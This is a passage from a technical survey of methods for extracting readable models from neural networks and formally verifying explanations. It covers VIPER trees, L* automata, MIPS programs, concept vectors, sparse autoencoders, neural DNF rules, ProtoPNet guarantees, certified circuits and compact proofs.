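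2. VIPER labels every recorded state with the action that the network would take, and adds the results to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training set from these examples, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Running the trees matters because their mistakes can lead to states the network would never have reached, and later trees need examples of what to do in those states.

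VIPER takes the first two steps from DAGGER, an older imitation method, and adds the third. It uses the network's estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the reward expected from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action. Suppose that in one state the network's choice is worth 10 and the worst action 9.5, and that in another the values are 10 and 0. The weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second state is 20 times as likely to enter the training set.

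Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why a policy's rate of agreement with the network is a poor guide to its performance. In the example, a policy that differs from the best policy at a single step receives no reward, while another that differs at nearly every step receives almost the full reward.

The clearest demonstration of verification uses a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if it reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in test games. The goal was to prove that, assuming a minimum vertical speed, a ball starting in the upper half of the screen would always be moving upwards again within 40 steps. Within each of a finite number of regions, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the requirement can be written as a long formula of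 linear inequalities. Z3, a general-purpose solver, searches for a starting state that violates the requirement.

Z3 found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. From this case, the researchers identified a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a test at the top of the tree to replace it with a safer one. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Z3 then proved for each repair that the player never loses, and every check took under five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but nobody knows whether it had others. The proof therefore applies to the system only if the developers deploy the repaired tree.

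A comparison on Atari Pong shows how much easier a tree is to check than a neural network. The extracted tree had 769 nodes and a perfect score, whereas DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. For five states, calculating how far the state could change before the tree's action changed took just under three seconds per state. For a neural network that played the same game, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

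The trees that VIPER extracted took inputs such as the position and speed of the ball, which someone had already extracted from the screen's pixels. VIPER therefore begins with the kind of named variables that disentanglement tries to learn. It also cannot supply a property that the original policy lacks. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, both the network and the tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target position. Getting a stable tree required extracting one from a conventional controller that came with stability guarantees. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read.

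*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to extract decision trees for several agents that act in the same environment. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. A finite automaton works similarly, but it has a fixed number of states, each labelled "accept" or "reject", and a rule for moving between them. If a network has learned to recognise a simple pattern, an automaton may be able to describe everything the network does.

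The main extraction method uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher returns a sequence on which it fails.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) describes the table that L* builds from membership queries. Each row is a possible beginning of a sequence, and each column is a possible continuation.

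| Beginning | Nothing follows | 1 follows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Reject |
| 0 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Accept |
| 10 | Reject | Accept |
| 11 | Accept | Reject |

Beginnings with identical rows belong to the same state, so this table gives an automaton with two states. A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. L* then checks the automaton with an equivalence query and adds rows or columns if the query returns a counterexample.

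A network can easily answer membership queries, because it only has to classify the sequence. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates the answer by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one L* built. When the two disagree on a sequence, the network's classification shows which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them in two.

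Earlier methods fixed the regions in advance. One divided each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, eight numbers give 256 regions, but 100 give about 10³⁰. Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and add another only when a real sequence requires it. Each counterexample is a sequence on which the automaton and the network disagree, and every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual sequences.

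The method does not prove that the final automaton and the network are equivalent, because the two automata may agree with each other while both differ from the network. For some networks the process takes so long that the researchers stop it at a time or size limit and use the latest automaton. The method still found faults that ordinary testing had missed. Some networks had classified every training and test sequence correctly but misclassified some of the counterexamples, which showed that they had not learned the intended pattern.

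An extracted automaton is straightforward to compare with a specification in the same form, because an algorithm can decide whether two finite automata accept the same sequences. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers. It notes that L* takes time polynomial in the number of states, provided that the teacher can answer both kinds of query. Equivalence queries remain difficult to answer.

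### From a recurrent network to a Python program

A reader can learn very little from an automaton with thousands of states, even if it is exact. If the states have some arithmetic structure, a program can describe the same behaviour in a few lines. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that looks for that structure and writes the program automatically.

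MIPS begins by training its own recurrent network, which uses one function, f, to update the hidden state and another, g, to produce the output:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

Here, xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output. MIPS searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a batch of 65,536 test examples.

Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. When f is linear, multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix doesn't change the output if the other weights change to compensate, so the trained weights are an arbitrary choice among many equivalent sets. MIPS picks a simpler set in which the components of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, this step produces a program that stores those numbers and adds them up, whereas without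 it the program's variables start at values such as 198 and 483.

The third step turns the hidden states into discrete symbols. MIPS records the hidden states for all the training examples and looks for clusters. In some tasks the clusters form a regular grid, which suggests that the network stores whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 each equal 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS replaces them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other tasks the number of clusters is a power of two, which suggests that the network stores bits. MIPS then tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows quickly, from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four.

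With discrete states, f and g become tables that list an output for every input. In the last step, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce these tables and inserts them into a Python program with a loop.

The network for binary addition shows the result. It reads two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the smallest. Its hidden states form four clusters, which correspond to two bits. MIPS found that one bit is the output and the other is the carry:

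- new output = carry XOR first digit XOR second digit
- new carry = 1 if carry + first digit + second digit is greater than 1, and otherwise 0

If the carry is 1 and the digits are 1 and 0, the output is 0 and the new carry is 1. This is the addition method children learn at school, in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language with tools for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set. They had to do part of this work by hand.

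Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or whole numbers, and counted a task as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when it had to write a program from example lists, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is dated and has little bearing on explanation. More relevantly, the study included only tasks that its networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures are all failures of extraction.

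The MIPS paper identifies two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong numbers in the tables, so no simple formula fits. Others store information as a continuous quantity, so there are no discrete states to find. This happened on tasks that require finding the number that has occurred most often. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and on finding the largest number so far, so small changes to a task can make MIPS fail.

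MIPS is strong evidence that extraction can recover a readable algorithm from a network and that ordinary software tools can then verify it. It is weaker evidence that this would work for models already in use, because MIPS trained every network itself and chose the smallest that worked. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and larger networks to future work.

### Concepts in the activations

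Extracting a tree or program requires inputs or states that are already easy to turn into symbols. For a network that reads pixels, an investigator may first have to find concepts in its activations. Stan and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss research on concepts because it often uses different vocabulary.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from labelled examples of a concept. To test for "red", an investigator collects pictures of red things and random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector, v, points from the random group towards the red group.

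The next step measures whether moving in this direction would raise the score for a class. With a for a picture's activations and h(a) for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) gives the score's response to a small change in each activation. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is their dot product, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "red" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. To rule out a chance result, the investigator repeats the procedure with different random pictures and compares the TCAV scores with those for meaningless directions.

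This lets an investigator ask about a concept that nobody considered during training, using a modest number of examples. As with a probe, colour and shape must not coincide in the examples, which the investigator can ensure by including red squares and circles, even if the original training set had none. The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a score of 1 means that "red" helps in every picture, even if only slightly.

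A sparse autoencoder doesn't require labelled concepts. It takes a layer's activations, a, and computes a strength for each of a large number of features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ).

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum,

â = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and c is a constant. Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any one input. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Developers usually provide many more features than the layer has units, so that different inputs can use different small sets of them.

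The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the network represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions, and a red triangle has a strength of 1 in each. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2, while one feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If red and triangle always occur together, the penalty is therefore lower with a single "red triangle" feature, even though the network represents the two properties separately. As with the beta-VAE, good reconstruction does not guarantee that the learned features match the true factors.

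The features also have no names at first. A person usually looks at the inputs that produce a feature's highest strengths and proposes a description. Developers now train sparse autoencoders on large language models, which yields too many features to name by hand. Michaud and colleagues cite efforts to have language models write the labels instead. A label from either source is a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

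### Networks trained to convert into rules

TCAV and sparse autoencoders can identify concepts without giving the rule that connects them to the output. *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) criticizes most concept-based methods for identifying relevant concepts without explaining how the classifier combines them. It proposes a method between the two routes, which constrains the network during training so that a logical formula is easier to extract afterwards.

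The network takes named concepts as inputs and gives each one a relevance score between 0 and 1. An extra term in the training objective favours scores that concentrate on a few concepts. After training, the researchers run the data through the network and record each case as a row in a table, with every relevant concept and the output rounded to true or false. They join the true rows into a formula. For the coloured shapes, this could give "red and triangle". The data contain no blue triangles, so the table has no row for them, and the formula classifies them as negative even though nobody has checked what the network does with them. The formula also omits concepts with a relevance below 0.5, although the network still receives them in weakened form.

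Neural disjunctive normal form models make the conversion more direct. A formula is in disjunctive normal form if it is an "or" of several "ands", such as "(red and triangle) or (blue and large)". The network has one layer of nodes that behave approximately like "and" and another whose nodes behave approximately like "or". Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. An "and" node computes

tanh( Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + max|wᵢ| − Σᵢ|wᵢ| )

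and counts as true if the result is positive. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. If every weight is −6, 0 or 6, the node provably matches a logical "and". A weight of 6 means that the input must be true, −6 means that it must be false, and 0 means that it does not matter.

Training rarely produces such tidy weights, even with a penalty for other values. The older remedy is thresholding, which sets weights below some cut-off to 0 and the rest to 6 or −6. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows why this loses accuracy. Its example node has the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The largest absolute weight is 6 and the absolute weights add up to 18, so the constant is 6 − 18 = −12. If all five inputs match the signs of their weights, the sum before tanh is 18 − 12 = 6. If one input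 with a small weight fails to match, the sum drops by 4 to 2, which still counts as true. If two fail, it drops to −2, which counts as false. A single mismatch on a large weight lowers the sum to −6.

The node therefore requires both of the heavily weighted conditions and at least two of the other three. A single "and" cannot express this. With a low cut-off, the rule keeps all five conditions and rejects three of the four input combinations that the node accepts. With a higher cut-off, it keeps only the two heavily weighted conditions and accepts four combinations that the node rejects.

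Baugh and colleagues call such a node entangled, meaning here that several rules share one set of weights, not that factors of variation share a variable. To split the node, they look for the largest groups of conditions that can fail together without changing the answer. The absolute weights in such a group add up to less than half the largest weight. In the example, half the largest weight is 3, so any one of the lightly weighted conditions can fail, but not two, because their weights add up to 4. The method therefore creates three "and" nodes, each of which leaves out one of the lightly weighted conditions. Together, they accept exactly the same inputs as the original.

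Splitting reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than thresholding did on nine of ten datasets. On data about poisonous mushrooms, thresholding reduced the score by 0.316 and splitting by 0.029. On a model of gene activity in budding yeast, the losses were 0.159 and 0.007. The resulting rule sets were also compact, averaging about 28 rules on a diabetes dataset, compared with about 31,000 branches for an ordinary decision tree. The rules had an F1 score of 0.861 and the tree 0.871.

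The exception was Covertype, a dataset for predicting types of forest, where splitting lost 0.043 and thresholding 0.036. The method is exact only when the inputs to a node are exactly 1 or −1. The "or" nodes receive intermediate values from the "and" nodes, and forcing those values to be strictly true or false can change the final answer. For Covertype, an ordinary neural network also turned the measurements into true-or-false inputs, so those inputs have no readable definition. On some other datasets, the model learned simple cut-offs instead, so an input might mean "glucose is above this level".

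Splitting can also be slow. In the worst case the method checks every combination of a node's inputs, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Baugh and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds per node in their timing tests. They suggest training sparser networks, whose nodes use fewer inputs.

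## The case for proving explanations against the network itself

The rules of a split neural disjunctive normal form model are exact only for strictly true or false inputs, but a reader can't tell this from the rules themselves. Researchers in formal explainable AI, which applies software verification methods to explanations, think the problem is general. In their view, neither designing a model to be readable nor extracting a readable description from it verifies an explanation until someone states a condition and shows that it guarantees the output.

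AuditAI and VIPER also lead to proofs, but those proofs concern how a system behaves, such as whether it ever loses at Pong. A proof of an explanation shows that the stated reason always leads to the stated output. If the explanation is that a predictor marks a picture positive because it shows a triangle, the proof must show that the predictor never marks a picture of a triangle negative.

### Sufficient explanations and how to find them

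Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, state this condition for a predictor κ that assigns the class c to an input v. A set X of the input's features is a sufficient explanation if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

In other words, if the features in X keep their values, the class never changes, however the other features vary. For example, when the concept bottleneck for coloured shapes, with every concept restricted to 0 or 1, classifies a small red triangle, the class depends on "triangle" alone, so the set {triangle} is sufficient. The set {red, small} is not sufficient, because a small red circle scores −1 and is classified as negative.

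The set {triangle, red} is sufficient too, but "red" adds nothing to the guarantee. An explanation is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, though a smaller explanation may still exist. Suppose a different rule marks a picture positive if it shows a triangle, or if the shape is red and large. For a large red triangle, {triangle} and {red, large} are both subset-minimal, although the first has half as many conditions. A person who receives only one of them learns a true reason for the answer but not the whole rule.

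To test whether an explanation is sufficient, a verifier searches for an input that keeps the values of the features in X but that the network assigns to a class other than c. If no such input exists, the explanation is sufficient. To find a subset-minimal explanation, an investigator can start with all the features fixed and free them one at a time, repeating the test after each change. If the remaining fixed features are still sufficient, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the investigator fixes it again.

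Paul and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man puzzle on a grid of 25 cells, where the output is the length of the shortest path from the player to a flag. To explain why the path has at least five steps, they remove the ghosts one by one. If the shortest path stays the same length without a ghost, that ghost is irrelevant. The remaining ghosts and the positions of the player and the flag explain the answer.

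The same search is much harder inside a neural network. For networks built from piecewise linear functions, a solver can answer a query exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers, including AuditAI, therefore compute bounds instead, which is faster but can leave the query undecided.

For an image classifier, a sufficient explanation is usually a set of pixels that guarantees the class whatever colours the other pixels take. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong level for a human reader. They move the guarantee to a representation that developers designed for people to read.

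### Two penguins with the same explanation

ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Rudin helped develop, explains each decision by comparing parts of the new picture with parts of training pictures. Its encoder turns the picture into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. During training, the network selects patches from the training pictures as prototypes, meant to be typical of their classes. For a new picture, it computes the similarity of every patch to every prototype. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and a weighted sum of the activations gives the score for each class. The explanation shows the prototypes with the highest activations.

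Soria and colleagues built a small example with two species and five prototypes. They named the prototypes only to help the reader, since ProtoPNet neither receives nor produces names for them.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first picture | Activation, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
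| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Score for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

The network classifies the first bird as a royal penguin, by 115 to 47. An explanation that lists only the top prototype amounts to "the royal beak has an activation of 8, and nothing else has a higher one". That is equally true of the second picture, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115. The royal beak did contribute 80 points to the first decision, so every number in the explanation is correct. But the explanation cannot be the reason for the decision, because it also holds when the network chooses emperor penguin.

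This fault occurs in a built-in explanation, at the step where the weights are the computation. The weights are faithful, but the explanation lists only some of the terms in the sum.

### From bounds on activations to a proof

To repair the explanation, Soria and colleagues add prototypes until the listed activations force the class. Each candidate explanation puts bounds on all the activations. The listed ones have their exact values, and every other activation lies between 0 and the lowest value on the list. The royal penguin's lead over the emperor is

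10 · royal beak + 15 · royal crest − 10 · emperor beak − 10 · neck patch − 2 · back and belly.

The lead is a weighted sum, so it is lowest when all activations with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and all those with negative weights are at the top. If the explanation lists only the royal beak, the other four activations can lie anywhere from 0 to 8. The lowest possible lead is then 80 + 0 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96, so the explanation does not guarantee the class.

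The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, with an activation of 3. Adding it to the explanation also lowers the limit for the three unlisted prototypes from 8 to 3. The lowest possible lead is now 80 + 0 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14. Because this is positive, the statement "royal beak 8, emperor neck patch 3, and nothing else above 3" guarantees the answer. With more than two classes, the method repeats the calculation for every competing class.

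The added prototype counts against the prediction, but it belongs in the explanation because its low value limits the evidence for the other species. An explanation that lists only supporting evidence would leave out this limit.

Soria and colleagues also derive bounds from the geometry of the representation, using conditions on individual patches. If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the emperor beak prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak prototype. ProtoPNet converts a distance d into a similarity of ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so this patch's similarity to the emperor beak cannot exceed about 0.06. A tighter variant uses each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch lies where the spheres intersect, and each additional sphere can narrow that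 region. For example, two spheres of radius 5 with centres 6 apart intersect within a sphere of radius 4.

The geometric methods add pairs of patches and prototypes until the bounds guarantee the class, then try to remove each pair. They need no solver, and the number of checks grows only with the square of the explanation's length. Because the calculation starts after the encoder, as in AuditAI, it takes little compute but cannot establish that the activation called "royal beak" responds to beaks.

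### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven image datasets and measured how many prototypes the list needed to guarantee the prediction.

| Dataset | Average | When the prediction was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
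| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every dataset except MNIST, a guarantee took more than ten prototypes on average. On CIFAR-100, it took about nine-tenths of the model's prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for these models are misleading. The averages don't quite support "nearly all", since a minority of very long explanations can raise a mean. The check is also conservative because it covers every combination of activations within the bounds, including some that perhaps no picture produces. A list may therefore fail the check even if no real picture is a counterexample. But the burden of proof lies with whoever offers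 the shorter list, and ProtoPNet's explanations come with no argument that they are enough.

On CIFAR-10, where the encoder produces a single patch, the triangle method needed 8.7 conditions instead of 41.4. On the bird pictures, which have 49 patches each, it needed about 670 pairs for correct predictions. For wrong predictions, the proof succeeded only when the explanation listed all 98,000 pairs. The researchers suggest that the length of an explanation could serve as a warning that the model is uncertain. The tighter sphere method exceeded its two-day time limit on the higher-resolution datasets.

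In *Beyond L_2* (August 2026), Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended the method to prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways, such as by the angle between two vectors or by a probability density. They could then compare designs by how many prototypes a guarantee requires. On the bird pictures, the average list had 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 95 for a Gaussian version, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. The four networks had accuracies between 81.4% and 86.8%.

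PIP-Net's lists are short because of its design. At each patch, its similarities add up to 1, so once the list accounts for 0.9 of the total, no unlisted prototype can exceed 0.1 there. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so a few activations determine the predicted class's score exactly. One of the methods uses this to produce a guaranteed explanation in under a tenth of a second on the flower and pet pictures. The variation around the average of 18 is wide, with a standard deviation of 38. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the geometric methods ran out of time on the bird pictures, leaving only the simple list.

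### Circuits with certificates

For ordinary networks, which lack the readable last step of prototype networks, Hadad and colleagues certify circuits. To compare a circuit with the full network, they copy the circuit, replace the components outside it with constants, and join the copy and the original into a larger network with a shared input. This network outputs both results, so a standard verifier can check that they stay within a tolerance δ of each other throughout a region around a set of pictures.

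Holding the components outside the circuit constant is a weak point, because a circuit that works when they equal zero may fail when they take other values. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee. The circuit and the full network receive separate inputs, and the components outside the circuit take their values from the full network. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays close to the correct one for every value that inputs from a continuous region can produce in those components.

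They tested the first guarantee on four image datasets by running two versions of the same search. The search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the remaining circuit still passes a check. One version used sampled inputs for the check, and the other used a proof over the region. They built 100 circuits per dataset with each version. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which each detect one local pattern, for the other datasets.

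| Dataset | Robust circuits, sampling | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits from the second version were robust, which follows from how the search worked. They had about one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, so most of the sampled circuits were missing only a little, but those few components determined whether the explanation held throughout the region. Finding a certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

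The second guarantee gave similar results. Of the circuits that researchers would normally accept after setting the other components to zero or their average values, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the dataset and the choice of constants. Certification took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

Small circuits are easier to read, but "minimal" can mean several things. The toy exclusive-or network has another correct circuit with three components. One copies the second input, and the other two each copy the first input and cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that tests only single removals would stop there. But removing both copies of the first input together leaves a correct circuit with one component.

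Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. Under certain conditions, requiring both guarantees at once ensures that condition holds. The resulting circuit is then subset-minimal, though not necessarily the smallest. To limit how small a correct circuit can be, they look for groups of components where every correct circuit must include at least one member of each group. The smallest set that includes a member of every such group is the smallest possible correct circuit. Finding only some of the groups still gives a lower bound on circuit size, and in some runs the circuits matched it exactly.

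### Understanding as a way to shorten a proof

A certified circuit takes more computation than a sampled one because the verifier uses no information about how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask whether understanding the network can shorten a proof about it. If so, proof length can be used to measure how well the network is understood.

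The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single layer, whose attention mechanism sets how much attention each number gets. They studied the networks' weights and found a simple algorithm. The model gives larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of one. It then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest dominates the output.

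The theorem to prove is that the model's accuracy over all possible lists is at least b. Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that for any model of this type, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The researchers then run the calculation on one model's weights to get b. Almost all of the proof's length is in the calculation, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

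| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the whole algorithm | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The longest proof requires no understanding. It runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million of them, and counts the correct answers.

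The proof in the middle row relies on the model combining three separate paths. One determines where the model attends, one copies what it attends to, and one passes the last number straight to the output. Because of this structure, the researchers can infer that the model is correct on a complicated list from its results on simpler ones. For example, the model must be correct on the list 3, 17, 60, 25 if it is correct on every list that ends in 25, has 60 as its largest number and mixes in at most one of 3 and 17. The calculation therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers, and it counts a list as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler lists.

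The shortest proofs do not check even those combinations one by one. Attention depends mainly on the size of the number that receives it and hardly at all on the last number in the list, so the calculation can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

A bound becomes useless if it assumes the worst too often. Suppose a total has two parts. The first is 10 in case A and 0 in case B. The second is within 1 of 0 in case A and within 1 of 10 in case B. The total is never below 9. But a calculation that takes the worst value of each part separately combines 0 from case B with −1 from case A and gets −1. The researchers fix this by moving the predictable share of the second part (0 in case A, 10 in case B) into the first. The first part is then 10 in both cases, the second is at worst −1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, the average accuracy proved by the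 shortest proofs fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but how much weaker depended on the explanation. Many of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on size, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. Proof therefore measures how faithful an explanation is, not only whether it is true or false.

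Such a measure could help decide between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right, though each seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for several of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation, including accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi contributed to a proof in Gross and colleagues' paper, so their opinion is not fully independent.

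### Errors that accumulate

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is noise. In their models, the matrix that determines attention is almost entirely the "size" pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next component, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But that matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each factor separately to save computation, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing.

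If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign must allow for a sum as large as 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel in a network. If they are right, some networks may behave reliably even though no compact proof of this exists.

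*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses another obstacle, which is that people had to write each of these proofs by hand for one model and one task. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The paper shows how to derive a proof from any crosscoder, layer by layer. Let εₗ be the largest possible gap between the real activations at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

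εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error that arises at this layer. If K is 2 and t is 0.1 at every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers it exceeds 100.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. A common type of neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If one feature contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Considering each feature alone would give outputs of 3 and 0, for a total of 3. The paper uses the size of such discrepancies to measure how strongly features interact, and so how much the list of features leaves unexplained.

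In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the input to a typical neuron. A training penalty on interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, this preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. The features remained about as easy to describe in words.

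The bound for the whole model is still vacuous, meaning it is too weak to rule out even useless performance. Bounds are informative only for individual layers of one type, and the formula for interactions does not yet cover attention. The penalty is useful in practice, but the proof so far shows only that the approach can work in principle.

### Long explanations, small networks and small regions

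Soria and colleagues acknowledge that explanations with as many as 239 parts are arguably unreadable. They blame the prototype networks, which need that many components to settle a decision, and argue that this weakens the networks' claim to be interpretable. PIP-Net's results support this argument, because its different design allowed much shorter explanations with the same kind of guarantee. Soria and colleagues also note that they did not prune redundant prototypes after training, a common step that would have shortened every list.

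Paul and colleagues shorten explanations by dividing up the task. In one of their examples, the system decides whether one handwritten binary number is greater than another. A network reads each digit from a separate picture, and a symbolic rule compares the results. For 000 and 101 the answer is no, and the method explains the rule's decision first. A three-digit number that starts with 0 is at most 3, and one that starts with 1 is at least 4, so the two leading digits are enough to determine the answer. The verifier then has to explain only the pictures of those two digits, and the other four pictures can contain anything. This works only if the developers gave the system a symbolic component and the network reads each picture independently. As with PIP-Net, the proof is short because of choices made before training.

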